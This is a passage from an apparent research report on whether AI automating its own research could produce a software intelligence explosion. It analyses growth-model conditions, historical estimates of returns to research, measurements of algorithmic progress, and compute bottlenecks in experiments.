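| 90% | 10 | 100 |
| 99% | 100 | 10,000 |
| 99.9% | 1,000 | 1,000,000 |
| 100% | No human ceiling | No human ceiling |

Automating the first half of the tasks raises the strict ceiling from 1 to 2, while going from 99 to 99.9 per cent raises it from 100 to 1,000. The last tasks matter most because they hold up everything else. As an example, Charles Jones points out in *A.I. and Our Economic Future* (2026) that computers invert matrices very quickly, but people still have to decide which matrix to invert.

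These ceilings apply to research output, and the lasting effect on growth is weaker still. Aghion and colleagues show that if the automated share rises once and then stops, the level of technology rises but its long-run growth rate does not. Suppose that research staff and algorithmic efficiency both triple each year, so r = 1, and that AI then makes 90 per cent of the work instant. With λ = 0.6, the tenfold rise in research effort makes progress about four times as fast at first, but rising difficulty gradually slows it back to a tripling each year. Efficiency ends up ten times higher than it would have been, which equals about two years of progress at the usual rate.

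Full automation could change how research progresses because it removes the human input that holds it back. Until then, the long-run pace depends on the number of people and the share of tasks they keep, and even a very small fixed share leaves a ceiling. Once AI does every task, research labour is C × A, which grows with every improvement, and whether progress accelerates depends on r.

Research would keep getting harder even if AI automated 100 per cent of it. Aghion and colleagues compare research to fishing, where AI may solve a problem with the fishermen but the pond still holds the same fish. They add that some of the rising difficulty may come from human limits, since each generation of scientists has more to learn before it can contribute. An AI system that can absorb far more of what is known may avoid that part of the difficulty. If so, values of β estimated from human research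 are too high for AI.

The other obstacle they raise is a task that AI does but cannot make much more productive. Computers became about a hundred billion times faster between the Second World War and 2016, while power stations made only modest gains because of the laws of thermodynamics. Output comes to depend on the tasks that are essential and hard to improve, even if no person is involved in them.

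The argument that acceleration requires full automation also assumes that σ is below 1. Aghion and colleagues find that partial automation can be enough for an explosion when σ = 1. Automating a share α of the tasks would then change the condition in the fixed-compute equation from λ > β to αλ > β. With λ = 0.6 and β = 0.5, growth would accelerate once AI did more than 83 per cent of the research tasks.

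### How quickly the human share shrinks

In practice, the human share of tasks should fall as AI improves rather than stay fixed. Suppose that AI takes over half of the remaining human tasks each year and that all tasks must be done in fixed proportions. A constant staff then has half as many tasks to cover each year, which has the same effect as doubling the staff annually. Aghion and colleagues find that this kind of steady automation can sustain exponential growth without any new researchers. For growth to accelerate, better AI has to automate the remaining tasks fast enough to more than offset the rising difficulty of research.

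Forecasts of how much automation will speed up growth in the wider economy differ greatly. *Past Automation and Future A.I.* (Jones and Tonetti, 2026) simulates an economy in which automation produces ideas and ideas produce more automation. In the version fitted to the American private sector, yearly growth speeds up but reaches only 2.5 per cent by 2075. When the whole economy behaves like the computer industry, income becomes infinite, but only once the last weak links disappear, around 2060.

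Jones and Tonetti's history of past growth also shows why the number of tasks machines can do matters. They estimate that 87 per cent of the growth in American private-sector productivity since 1950 would have been lost if machines had improved as they did but never taken on new tasks. The estimate is shaky because they asked ChatGPT's Deep Research tool which tasks industry had automated in each year.

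Davidson, Halperin and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?*, get a much faster result than Jones and Tonetti. In a simple simulation, full automation of software research and 5 per cent automation in other sectors lead to a singularity within six years. They find that bottlenecks do not prevent this outcome if automation advances fast enough. Jones and Tonetti's simulation extrapolates from decades of machines replacing labour, while this one starts with an entire research sector already automated.

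### Capability and efficiency

When a model treats all research labour as a single quantity, enough weak researchers can always replace a strong one. Tadepalli (2026) objects in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* that no number of first-year computer science students would do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's original GPT models. Likewise, if an AI system cannot do a task, running more copies of it will not get the task done. Ord similarly argues that the Jones equation with AI labour describes an explosion in efficiency, or in the amount of labour, rather than in intelligence. He suggests that it may therefore understate what is possible, since AI could also work on making its successors smarter.

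Tadepalli separates progress in capability from progress in efficiency. Capability is the share of research tasks that AI can do, and efficiency is how much AI gets done on those tasks with a given amount of computing power. Unlike in everyday usage, better work on a task that AI can already do counts as efficiency.

The invented example below uses fixed proportions and measures AI labour by the number of human researchers that it equals.

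| Case | Human researchers | AI labour | Tasks AI can do | Total research capacity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 100 | 900 | 90% | 1,000 |
| Higher efficiency only | 100 | 9,900 | 90% | 1,000 |
| Higher capability only | 100 | 900 | 99% | 1,000 |
| Both | 100 | 9,900 | 99% | 10,000 |

Higher efficiency alone adds AI labour, but the same 100 people still limit how much research gets done. Higher capability alone spreads the same AI labour over more tasks, and people have to help with those tasks again. When both rise, research capacity grows tenfold.

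Tadepalli derives a condition for each. Let η be the percentage by which AI labour rises when the general level of AI technology rises by 1 per cent, and let μ be the percentage by which the human share of tasks falls. An intelligence explosion with fixed chips and staff requires both of these:

efficiency: λη ÷ β > 1

capability: λμ ÷ ((1−σ)β) > 1

In the simple equation, η is 1, so the efficiency condition is r > 1. The smaller of the two results sets the long-run pace. AI never takes over the last task in this model, but the human share approaches zero. Growth can still explode if that share falls fast enough, so complete automation is not the only way past the human bottleneck.

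To estimate capability, Tadepalli uses METR's time horizons and assumes that AI can do every task up to a certain length and none beyond it. Given a further assumption about how research work divides into short and long tasks, each doubling of the time horizon automates about 60 per cent of the work that people still do. The capability result is 3.45 and the efficiency result is 1.07, both with wide ranges that extend below 1. In a simulation that varied the inputs across published estimates, both conditions held in 49 per cent of draws. Tadepalli warns against treating this figure as the probability of an explosion.

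Efficiency was the tighter constraint in 80 per cent of the draws. This finding depends on task length being a good measure of difficulty. Choosing between two experiments may take an expert five minutes but still be too hard for a model that can write code for days. If many of the tasks left to people are like this, longer time horizons will automate less research than Tadepalli estimates, and capability could be the tighter constraint.

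### The loop as a product of elasticities

Cunningham and colleagues express the condition in terms of elasticities, without assuming how AI and people combine. An elasticity is the percentage change in one quantity caused by a 1 per cent change in another. The strength of a feedback loop is the product of the elasticities along it, because a change passes through each link in turn.

Two paths lead from today's algorithmic efficiency to the next improvement. One is direct: earlier discoveries make later ones easier or harder to find. In the Jones equation its elasticity is 1−β. The other runs through AI: better algorithms make a more capable model, the model adds to research effort, and the effort produces new algorithms. Growth accelerates if the two paths add up to more than 1. Subtracting 1−β from both sides and dividing by β gives the loop condition:

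return to research × response of research effort to capability × response of capability to efficiency > 1

Suppose that the return to research, r, is 1.2, that a 1 per cent gain in efficiency raises capability by 2 per cent on some scale, and that each 1 per cent gain in capability adds 0.3 per cent to total research effort. The product is 1.2 × 2 × 0.3 = 0.72, which is below 1, so growth slows down. If each 1 per cent gain in capability adds 0.5 per cent to research effort, the product is 1.2 and growth accelerates. The choice of capability scale does not affect the result, because stretching the scale raises one response and lowers the other in proportion. In the simple equation, research labour rises one for one with efficiency, so the last two factors multiply to 1 and the product is r.

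This version is easier to connect to data because it requires knowing only how much total research effort rises when models improve, not every detail of how research is produced. That increase is the hardest part to measure, and the tentative calibration by Cunningham and colleagues, which puts the loop below the threshold for now, depends heavily on it. The responses can also change over time. A product above 1 means that growth is accelerating now, but a new bottleneck could bring the product back below 1 next year.

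### Growth spurts

Uneven automation can produce a burst of acceleration that then stalls, which Cunningham and colleagues call a growth spurt. In their example, training a model involves two necessary processes, each initially using 50 units of computing power, and AI can improve only one of them. If AI makes that process ten times more efficient, the total falls from 100 units to 55. If AI makes it a hundred times more efficient, the total falls only to 50.5. Overall efficiency can never quite double, because the other process still needs 50 units.

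As the process improves, further gains in it reduce the total cost by less. At the start, a 1 per cent gain cuts the total cost by about half a per cent. After the tenfold gain it cuts the total by 0.09 per cent, and after the hundredfold gain by only 0.01 per cent. The loop condition can therefore hold at first and fail later, even if AI's research ability stays the same. Progress resumes if AI learns to improve the other process.

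A spurt can also end because an improvement has a limit. If the low-level programs on a company's chips already reach half of the chips' theoretical speed, perfect programs would run only twice as fast. Other algorithms have improved by factors of thousands and may have much further to go. Cunningham and colleagues expect AI to help most where checking a result takes few resources, as in making a finished model run faster, and less with new network designs, which take more resources to test.

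Acceleration may also be confined to certain skills. The feedback loop requires only the skills that improve algorithms, which Cunningham and colleagues call narrow capabilities. Broad capabilities, which matter to the rest of the economy, can grow much more slowly if they depend on scarce data from outside the laboratory. AI could then improve rapidly in software and mathematics while making ordinary progress in fields where success is harder to check. Narrow capabilities could still improve broad ones, since a system built to optimise algorithms might discover a way for models to learn from far fewer examples, which would help in every field.

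### A loop that runs through several companies

The models so far treat AI development as one loop, but improvements also spread between companies. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* extends the threshold to a network of companies. It defines a company's reproduction number as the gain in research productivity the company gets back from an improvement, divided by the rate at which further progress gets harder. Only the part of the gain that survives testing and reaches the next model counts. If none of the gain is lost, and AI supplies the labour as in the simple equation, this number equals λ/β.

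If each unit of improvement at a company leads to only 0.7 units of further improvement there, the company cannot sustain an acceleration alone. Two such companies could sustain one together if each unit of improvement at either also led to 0.4 units at the other. When both improved by one unit, each would then gain a further 0.7 + 0.4 = 1.1 units, and the gains would grow with each round. If only 0.2 units transferred, each would gain 0.9 units and the gains would shrink toward zero. Measurements inside a single company could therefore miss an acceleration across the industry, and greater secrecy could weaken such an acceleration.

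In this model, raising the baseline pace of research by hiring more staff or buying more chips does not change the reproduction number, because difficulty then rises faster by the same proportion. The time needed to develop a new model also limits the acceleration. With a reproduction number of 1.5 and a six-month cycle, the effect of an extra improvement can grow at most 1.5-fold per cycle, or 2.25-fold per year, however fast the research goes. A company can therefore be above the threshold for some time before anyone can see it in the pace of progress.

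### How much depends on the equations

The condition r > 1 is exact within the Jones equation, but that equation is only one possible model of growth. The essay *Second-wave endogenous growth models and automation* argues that effective altruists writing about AI have relied too heavily on it. Economists often support the equation with evidence that individual products take ever more research to improve. That evidence also fits a rival model in which entrepreneurs abandon a product once it gets too hard to improve and move to a new one that is easier to improve.

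AI research could follow either pattern. A constant β may describe progress well if developers keep refining one kind of network. But if they switch to a new design whenever the old one runs out of easy gains, measurements made within one design would overstate how hard progress is in the long run. A few lucky switches in the past could also make future switches look too easy. The Jones equation has no separate term for changes of design, so their effects end up in the estimate of β.

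The simple models with fixed computing power assume that every chip runs AI researchers, leaving none for experiments or training. They also assume that a better algorithm is equally useful at any scale. Cunningham and colleagues cite evidence that past algorithmic progress helped large training runs more than small ones. In the extreme case they describe, training compute limits how far better algorithms can raise capability, so with a fixed number of chips, capability would reach a ceiling even if AI researchers produced new algorithms without limit.

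They also offer a less restrictive explanation, which is that developers may have found algorithms suited to large training runs because they expected to keep buying more chips and had little reason to look for others. If chips became scarce, the AI researchers could look for algorithms that work better on existing hardware. Past data cannot show how many such algorithms exist, because no leading company has had to look for them with a fixed amount of computing power.

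## What past research records say about diminishing returns

In the growth models, much of the dispute depends on one number, the return to research r, which economists try to estimate from the history of other technologies and of AI itself. They need to measure how fast a technology improved and how fast the research effort behind it grew over the same years. If both grew at steady rates, r is the first rate divided by the second. For example, if a field's efficiency grew by 30 per cent a year while its research effort grew by 20 per cent, r would be about 1.5. It is difficult to find data on research effort that match the improvement being measured.

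### Chips, crops and medicine

In *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?*, Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2020) measured research productivity, which they defined as a technology's growth rate divided by the effective number of researchers, across a range of industries, products and firms. It fell sharply everywhere they looked. They estimated that chip makers now need more than 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s to keep doubling the number of transistors on a chip about every two years. Research productivity for crop yields fell by about 5 per cent a year. It fell at a similar rate for cancer and heart disease, measured as years of life saved per medical publication or clinical trial. For the American economy as a whole, it halved about every 13 years.

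The fall in research productivity, often cited by people who expect AI progress to slow, shows that β is above zero but not that r is below 1. The number of chip researchers rose 18-fold, a little over four doublings, while the number of transistors on a chip doubled about 20 times, so r was near 5. If better chips had supplied the research labour in proportion to their power, chip progress would have accelerated steeply, even though each idea was harder to find than the last. If crop yields grow by 2 per cent a year while the research behind them grows by 5 per cent, r for crops is 0.4. For the whole American economy, r is about a third.

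Values of r range from a third to five, so no general value can be applied to AI. Cunningham and colleagues conclude from this literature, and from later work on software, that progress in none of these fields would accelerate with a constant human staff. Even so, r can be above 1, because whether progress accelerates with a constant human staff depends only on β, while λ also matters once the technology supplies its own researchers.

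The choice of cases may also matter. Bloom and his co-authors looked into many more technologies than they reported, and dropped those for which they could not match research to results. For example, they dropped the price of light, which fell partly because of electric generators, fluorescent bulbs and LEDs, because they did not know how to count all the relevant research. The relevant research is also hard to count for AI, which draws on chip design, statistics, software engineering and the text of the internet.

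### Estimates for software and AI

Software should be easier to study, because programmers can run an old program and a new one on the same computer. In *Estimating Idea Production*, Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho (2024) tried several methods on American productivity, computer chess and other kinds of software. For chess they used Stockfish, a frequently updated open-source engine. Between 2013 and 2024, the computing power needed to match earlier versions kept falling, with small fluctuations and one large drop in 2020, when the developers added neural networks.

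They consider dividing one growth rate by the other good enough only for rough estimates, and it can give misleading results when λ is small. They therefore fitted versions of the Jones equation that allow for random noise and sudden jumps. These versions need more data, and small differences in their assumptions about noise substantially change the estimates of λ, β and r.

Measuring research input is a bigger problem than the statistics. For a chess engine, the input could be the number of people working on leading engines or the number working on game-playing programs worldwide. In a young field, the narrower count usually grows much faster because it starts from a lower base, so it gives a lower r. Counting people also leaves out the computers they use for experiments. Measuring spending instead is complicated by rising wages, because doubling the money does not then double the research.

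Erdil and colleagues hoped to use the data to choose between such measures. In many cases, none of them fitted significantly better than a version of the equation in which research effort had no effect. The data are often too few and too noisy to show how strong the effect of research is, though nobody doubts that it exists.

For AI, Forethought starts from the rate at which algorithms improve. The computing power needed to train a language model to a given level halved about every eight months between 2012 and 2023. That figure leaves out improvements developers make after the first phase of training. A single improvement of this kind is often worth more than a fivefold increase in training compute in a particular domain, and occasionally about a hundredfold. A separate estimate found that the cost of running a model of given quality halves every 3.6 months, but that includes the effects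 of cheaper chips and thinner profit margins. Forethought takes six months as a compromise, which means efficiency grows fourfold per year. It then compares this with growth in the number of human researchers and finds that efficiency has probably grown faster, so r is probably above 1.

The record of improvement varies widely with the field chosen for comparison. In image recognition, training efficiency doubled every 16 months between 2012 and 2019. In rougher analyses over shorter periods, it doubled every four to six months for translation, every four months for the game of Go and every 25 days for the video game Dota. Researchers have also examined families of computer algorithms in general. For very large problems, close to half of the families had seen essentially no improvement over several decades, while about a quarter had doubled in efficiency more than once a year. If AI switched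 from neural networks to another approach, its rate of improvement could be anywhere in that range.

### Algorithmic progress as a residual

Analysts can't observe algorithmic efficiency directly, so they take the improvement in models' performance, subtract what more computing power can explain, and attribute the remainder to better algorithms. Economists measure productivity the same way, and a mistake in any other part of the calculation ends up in the remainder. For example, Erdil and his co-authors mention two estimates of China's productivity growth after 1978, one of 3.6 per cent a year and the other close to zero. Much of the gap comes from disagreement about the Chinese economy's initial size.

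*Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024) estimated the eight-month halving time by fitting a statistical model to the results of more than 200 language models on standard collections of text. The range was 5 to 14 months, and a halving time of eight months corresponds to a gain of about 2.8 times a year. The developers with the most computing power may also have had the best algorithms, which would make the two effects hard to separate and could bias the estimate. By one later estimate, correcting for this would reduce the total gain since 2012 by about a factor of ten.

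Broader measures give faster rates. Ho and colleagues put the gain at about sixfold a year, using a common scale for benchmarks that includes finished models rather than only the first phase of training, called pretraining. In *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* (2026), Tom Davidson of Forethought mentions rumours of tenfold yearly gains inside AI companies. Part of the difference arises because measures of pretraining alone miss the change from ordinary models to reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before they answer. By one estimate, that change was worth about as much as ten times the pretraining compute.

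The table divides each rate by three possible growth rates of research input. The first two are the low and high estimates of staff growth at frontier laboratories between 2023 and 2025. The third counts only computing power, on the assumption that research compute grew as fast as training compute, by a factor of about 4.5 a year.

| Yearly gain in algorithmic efficiency | r if staff double each year | r if staff triple each year | r if compute is the only input |
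|---|---|---|---|
| 2.8-fold (pretraining, 2012–2023) | 1.5 | 0.9 | 0.7 |
| 4-fold (Forethought's compromise) | 2.0 | 1.3 | 0.9 |
| 6-fold (finished models, Ho and colleagues) | 2.6 | 1.6 | 1.2 |
| 10-fold (rumoured company figure) | 3.3 | 2.1 | 1.5 |

Most of the entries are above 1, but the periods do not match. The 2.8-fold rate is an average over years when research staff probably grew more slowly than after 2023, so the values in its row may be too low. The choice of column is a bigger uncertainty, because research uses both people and computers, and an analyst who gives computers more weight will find a lower r from the same history.

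Recent support for the faster rates comes from Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, who wrote in December 2026 that algorithmic progress had dominated the growth of model capabilities in recent years. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026), Kaplan adds that most of the Claude models released that year, including some that advanced the frontier, took fewer than 10^26 operations to train, and that public estimates of their training compute had typically been too high. According to a forum discussion in *backslashN's Shortform* (2026), the count includes the later phases of training. One commenter there pointed out that the largest models could have used more, since Kaplan said only "most".

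If outsiders overestimated Anthropic's compute, they may also have underestimated its algorithmic progress. Overstating compute only for recent models would attribute to compute some gains that came from better methods, while overstating every model's compute tenfold would not change the measured rate of algorithmic progress. Kaplan still calls compute "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research, and estimating r requires comparing the gains from algorithms with the growth in staff and experiments that produced them.

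Timing is another problem, because a company may make a discovery years before using it in a large model. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, published the company's record of perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text it has not seen, in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026). In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) found that the logarithm of perplexity on a set of OpenAI's own code fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026, and by about 0.156 a year after that. A forum user argues in *gw's Shortform* (2026) that this need not mean faster research, because OpenAI may have failed to scale up pretraining for two years, then solved the problem and applied two years of ordinary human research all at once. If so, dividing each year's progress by that year's research effort would give a very low r for those two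 years and a very high one for the year after.

### Gains that appear only at large scale

All of these rates assume that a better algorithm saves the same proportion of computing power in a small training run as in a large one. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues tested that assumption in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025). They started with the estimate that algorithms became 22,000 times more efficient between 2012 and 2023, and tried to identify which inventions produced the gain.

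Researchers replaced parts of a small, modern Transformer with older versions, one at a time, and measured how much more computing power the network needed to predict text equally well. The parts included the function each artificial neuron applies, the way the network keeps track of word order, and the optimiser, the procedure that adjusts the network's internal numbers. Most of the newer versions reduced the computing power needed by less than a factor of two. Multiplying the separate gains, together with the gain from the Transformer itself, predicted a 21.7-fold improvement over an older kind of network, but the actual improvement was 7.9-fold because the gains overlapped.

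Adding other researchers' estimates for three inventions that the team did not test raised the total to about 76-fold, which left a gap of almost 300-fold. The three inventions were the mixture of experts (a design that uses only part of the network for each word), better training data, and better ways of splitting text into pieces.

Gundlach and his co-authors then trained networks of different sizes. Before the Transformer, the usual network for language was the LSTM, which reads text one word at a time. An LSTM needed 7.9 times as much computing power as a modern Transformer to reach a modest level of performance and 29 times as much to reach a better one, so the Transformer's advantage grew with scale. A Transformer with 2017-style parts stayed about the same distance behind the modern one at every size.

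A second invention also helps mainly in large runs. Under an influential rule from 2020, developers were supposed to use most of any extra computing power for bigger networks. In 2022, researchers at DeepMind found that the amount of training data should grow just as fast as the network. The two rules give similar results for small models but diverge for large ones.

Extending these trends to the computing power of 2023, Gundlach and colleagues calculated that the switch to the Transformer improved algorithms 352-fold, the new rule for data 3.7-fold, and everything else they counted 2.6-fold, for a combined improvement of about 3,360-fold. On a logarithmic scale, where equal multiples count equally, the Transformer accounts for 72 per cent of this progress. Together with the data rule, the other invention whose benefit depends on scale, it accounts for 88 per cent. For runs limited to 10^16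 operations, which is tiny by today's standards, algorithms improved only about 20-fold over the whole period. By Moore's law, chips improved about 32-fold in a decade.

This changes the estimate of r considerably. If staff double yearly, the 3,360-fold gain, or about 2.1-fold a year, gives an r just above 1, while the 20-fold gain, or about 1.3-fold a year, gives an r of 0.4. The authors also suggest that the steady yearly rate in earlier work may largely reflect steady growth in computing power of about fourfold a year, which kept increasing the value of a few old inventions.

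The measured rate of efficiency growth can depend on which older algorithm is used for comparison. If a company trains ever larger mixture-of-experts Transformers without inventing anything new, its efficiency grows by about 63 per cent a year relative to LSTMs but stays at twice that of ordinary Transformers.

The figures for large scale are extrapolations, though. The biggest network in these experiments had 29 million parameters (adjustable numbers), while the networks of 2023 had many billions. A small error in the trend for LSTMs would change the 352-fold figure considerably. Few people have studied how to scale LSTMs, so better tuning might narrow the gap. The 6.5-fold difference between 3,360 and 22,000 remains unexplained. The study also stops in 2023 and leaves out reinforcement learning, which produced many later gains.

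### What happens when computing power stops growing

A software intelligence explosion would take place with a roughly fixed number of chips, so it matters whether algorithms can keep improving models when training runs do not get bigger. The extreme case that Cunningham and colleagues raise can be written as

C = min(A, T) × T

where C is capability, A is the quality of the algorithms and T is training compute. The smaller of A and T counts, and T then multiplies it. While A is below T, doubling A doubles capability. Once A reaches T, better algorithms have no effect until training runs grow.

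If algorithms (A) and compute (T) are both at 100, capability (C) is 10,000. Doubling A without buying chips leaves C at 10,000, but doubling T as well raises it to 40,000. An analyst looking back at the second case would see capability rise fourfold on twice the compute and credit the other factor of two to algorithms. That would be correct, since C would have risen only to 20,000 without the new algorithms. But the analyst would be wrong to expect the same gain from algorithms in a year without new chips. Records from a period in which T always grew can't show how a lack of new compute limits the gains from algorithms.

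Cunningham and colleagues reply that developers chose algorithms to suit growing computing power and could look for others. This is plausible for the leading companies but less plausible for universities. Thousands of university researchers had few chips and so had good reason to look for methods that work at small scale, yet the improvements that Gundlach's team tested still added up to little.

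However, small-scale progress has not been negligible. In *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, Patel and Han (2026) trained models with the public methods and datasets of each year from 2019 to 2025, using up to 10^19 operations. At that budget, better data made training 12 times more efficient, and better model recipes made it 3.7 times more efficient. If the two gains multiply, efficiency rose about 44-fold in six years, or 1.9-fold a year, with no growth in training compute. This is well below the sixfold and tenfold rates, but it could not have happened if algorithms had already reached a ceiling. The training needed to match GPT-2 has also fallen 700-fold since 2019, which supports the same conclusion. Kaplan's statement may support it too, at a much larger scale, but he gives only an upper limit on compute for most of the year's models. Without the compute of earlier models,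 we cannot tell how much they improved on a constant budget.

Davidson accepts that scale-dependent algorithms make an explosion less likely but argues that the effect is probably small. He thinks the bias is large only if someone credits an algorithm with gains from many years of growth in computing power after its discovery. A company that compares this year's algorithms with last year's includes only one year of such growth. In his invented example, a company trains a model with 10^25 operations in 2025 and a better one with 3 × 10^25 in 2026. The 2025 algorithms would have needed 10^26 operations to match the new model, so the gain appears to be about 3.3-fold. To remove the effect of scale, the company would use the 2026 algorithms to train a model with only 10^25 operations. If the 2025 algorithms need 2.5 × 10^25 to match that model, the gain at constant compute is 2.5-fold.

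The correction lowers the logarithm of the gain, on which r depends, by 24 per cent in this example. An estimated r of 1.2 would fall to 0.9, below the threshold of 1. The estimates in the table are so close to 1 that even a small bias could move them across it. Davidson asks AI companies to publish the comparison at constant compute, which would require one extra, smaller training run per generation.

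### From human researchers to AI ones

Nearly all of this history is about human researchers, and there are reasons to expect AI systems to do better or worse on the same problems. A growing field may have to hire people who are less suited to the work than its current members. If so, doubling the headcount less than doubles the effective effort, and an r calculated from headcounts is too low. Copies of an AI system do not get worse as a company adds more of them, although they may duplicate one another's ideas more than people do.

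In the historical record, staff and computing power also grew together. If AI systems took over the research, labour could grow a hundredfold while the number of chips stayed almost the same. No company has been in that position, so no estimate of r covers it. The more research depends on experiments, the more the historical record overstates the case for an explosion.

Estimating r from recent years raises a different problem, because AI systems have already been doing part of the research. Suppose a company triples its staff in a year, AI doubles what each person gets done, and algorithms improve tenfold. If research effort is measured by staff alone, it tripled and r is 2.1, but if the help from AI is included, it grew sixfold and r is 1.3. Without knowing how much AI contributed, the faster progress of 2026 is therefore weaker evidence of a high r than it seems.

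If the Transformer supplied most of a decade's measured progress, r averages long stretches of small refinements with one exceptional invention. Gundlach and his colleagues suspect that future gains may also depend on new designs, and that these are hard to recognise because they may look unremarkable or even worse than existing ones in small tests. AI systems might search through far more candidates than people could, but they would need large training runs to tell which ones were worth using.

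## Computing power, experiments and money as limits

AI researchers test most of their ideas by training models, which takes chips. If a company suddenly had a million AI researchers but no new chips, it would soon have far more ideas than it could try. The researchers could plan better and waste fewer runs, but once every experiment was as useful as possible, the pace would depend on how many experiments the chips could run. Ideas also get harder to find, so each improvement would take more experiments than the last, and progress would slow. Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) treats this compute bottleneck as one of the strongest objections to a software intelligence explosion.

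### How far thinking can replace experiments

Economists use a production function to describe how inputs combine. The simplest one that fits this problem is the Cobb-Douglas function:

research effort = K^γ × L^(1−γ)

K is the computing power available for research, L is research labour, and γ (gamma) is the weight given to computing power, between 0 and 1. With equal weights, a hundredfold increase in labour on the same chips raises research effort tenfold, and another hundredfold increase raises it tenfold again. Each added unit of labour contributes less than the one before, but research effort has no upper limit.

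The constant elasticity of substitution (CES) function is more general:

research effort = (γK^ρ + (1−γ)L^ρ)^(1/ρ), where ρ = (σ−1)/σ

Here σ is the elasticity of substitution between computing power and labour. At σ = 1, the CES function becomes Cobb-Douglas. When σ is below 1, ρ is negative, so L^ρ shrinks towards zero as labour grows, and the fixed supply of chips limits output.

Suppose the weights are equal, K and L both start at 1, and ρ = −0.4, so σ is about 0.71. Research effort also starts at 1. With unlimited labour, only the term for computing power is left, and effort rises to 0.5^(1/−0.4) = 2^2.5, or about 5.7. The table shows effort for other amounts of labour and other values of σ, with computing power held constant.

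| Research labour multiplied by | Effort at σ = 0.5 | Effort at σ = 0.71 | Effort at σ = 0.83 | Effort at σ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.8 | 2.4 | 2.8 | 3.2 |
| 100 | 2.0 | 3.9 | 6.0 | 10 |
| 1,000 | 2.0 | 4.9 | 10 | 32 |
| 1,000,000 | 2.0 | 5.6 | 24 | 1,000 |
| Unlimited | 2 | 5.7 | 32 | No ceiling |

Because of duplicated work, a 5.7-fold rise in effort makes progress only about 2.8 times as fast at λ = 0.6. The ceilings are lower than in the task model for the same σ, because people in that model could move to the tasks that AI left them, while the chips here already run experiments all the time.

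Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, put the CES function into the Jones equation. They asked when growth would explode on a fixed stock of chips once AI could fully replace human researchers. In terms of the return to research, r, their conditions are:

- If σ is above 1, r has to be above 1, as in the simple model.
- If σ is exactly 1, r has to be above 1/(1−γ).
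- If σ is below 1, β has to be negative, so that ideas get easier to find over time.

They consider a negative β fairly implausible, since progress would then accelerate even with a constant human staff.

The condition for σ = 1 is harder to meet than it looks. If companies buy inputs in the cheapest mix, an input's weight equals its share of spending, and Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that researchers' pay made up about a third of the cost of developing AI models. That would put γ near two thirds, so r would have to be above 3. If staff grow 2.5-fold a year and computing power 4.5-fold, research input grows about 3.7-fold a year with the same weights. A sixfold yearly gain in algorithmic efficiency then gives an r of about 1.4, and the rumoured tenfold gain gives about 1.8, both well below 3. On these numbers, a fixed stock of chips would prevent self-sustaining acceleration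 but would not put a ceiling on progress.

But this calculation counts only the raw number of operations, and better algorithms also reduce the number each experiment needs. If algorithmic efficiency doubles, the same chips can train twice as many models of a given capability and run twice as many AI researchers, so both inputs to research double. Since the CES function has constant returns to scale, research effort doubles too, and the condition for acceleration is again r > 1, whatever the value of σ.

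This works only if small experiments remain informative. Suppose instead that a useful experiment must be a certain fraction of the size of the company's largest training run. Better algorithms make experiments more powerful, but they improve the largest run just as much, so the company can still run only the same number of experiments at the required size. The dispute is therefore largely about whether researchers can keep learning from experiments that are ever smaller relative to the models they want to build.

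Some models leave the problem out. Tadepalli's baseline σ of 0.61 describes how well research tasks can replace one another, and the chips in that model only run AI researchers. Both conditions for an explosion held in 49 per cent of the simulations, but the simulations did not include time spent waiting for experiments.

### What companies use their chips for

The most detailed public estimate of a leading company's compute budget is Epoch AI's estimate for OpenAI in 2024. It is based on press reports about documents that OpenAI shared with investors that September, so the figures relied on projections for the last quarter. The documents listed $3 billion for training, $1.8 billion for running models for customers, and $1 billion for research, with the research cost spread over several years. Epoch AI assumed two years and so estimated that the research done in 2024 cost $2 billion. It added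 this to the training figure, because nobody outside OpenAI knew how the company separated the two, and got $5 billion for research and development.

Epoch AI estimated the cost of the final training runs separately, from the likely size of each model. For GPT-4.5, it assumed between 40,000 and 100,000 Nvidia H100 chips running for three to five and a half months. Its estimate for all the final runs was about $500 million, the basis for the claim that 90 per cent of OpenAI's research compute was used for other work.

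Two smaller Chinese companies divide their computing budgets in a similar way. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, used documents that MiniMax and Z.ai had to publish before selling shares in Hong Kong. Final training runs took 22.6 per cent of MiniMax's $141 million in R&D compute spending and 12.3 per cent of Z.ai's $216 million. MiniMax's figure depends heavily on a guess about one video model, and falls to about 12 per cent without that model family.

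Besides experiments, the remainder includes generating synthetic training data and training models that the company never releases. The figures measure money, and chips sit idle more often during experiments than during a final run, so the remainder's share of actual calculations is probably smaller than its share of spending. The split shows that companies find exploration worth a great deal of money. Skilled researchers were scarce and expensive in those years, however, so the split doesn't show how well more thinking could have replaced exploration.

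Running AI models as researchers now takes up chips that experiments also need. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research compute used to run coding models internally had grown 100-fold in six months. That share must therefore have started at 1 per cent or less. Cunningham and colleagues found no public data on how much any laboratory spends on running models for research.

### Two estimates with opposite answers

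Whitfill and Wu also tried to measure σ, using 27 yearly observations of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and the Chinese company DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. A company that wants to keep its costs down will use more of an input when it gets cheaper, and σ measures how much more. If computing power becomes 1 per cent cheaper relative to wages and companies respond by using 2 per cent more of it per employee, σ is 2.

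Whitfill and Wu estimated σ, the elasticity of substitution between labour and computing power, at 2.58 (standard error 0.34) when they measured computing power in raw operations. That would mean labour and chips can easily replace each other. When they instead counted how many experiments a company could run near the size of its largest models, the estimate was −0.10 (standard error 0.18). σ cannot be negative in their model, but this estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero, and a σ of zero would mean that experiments and labour have to grow together.

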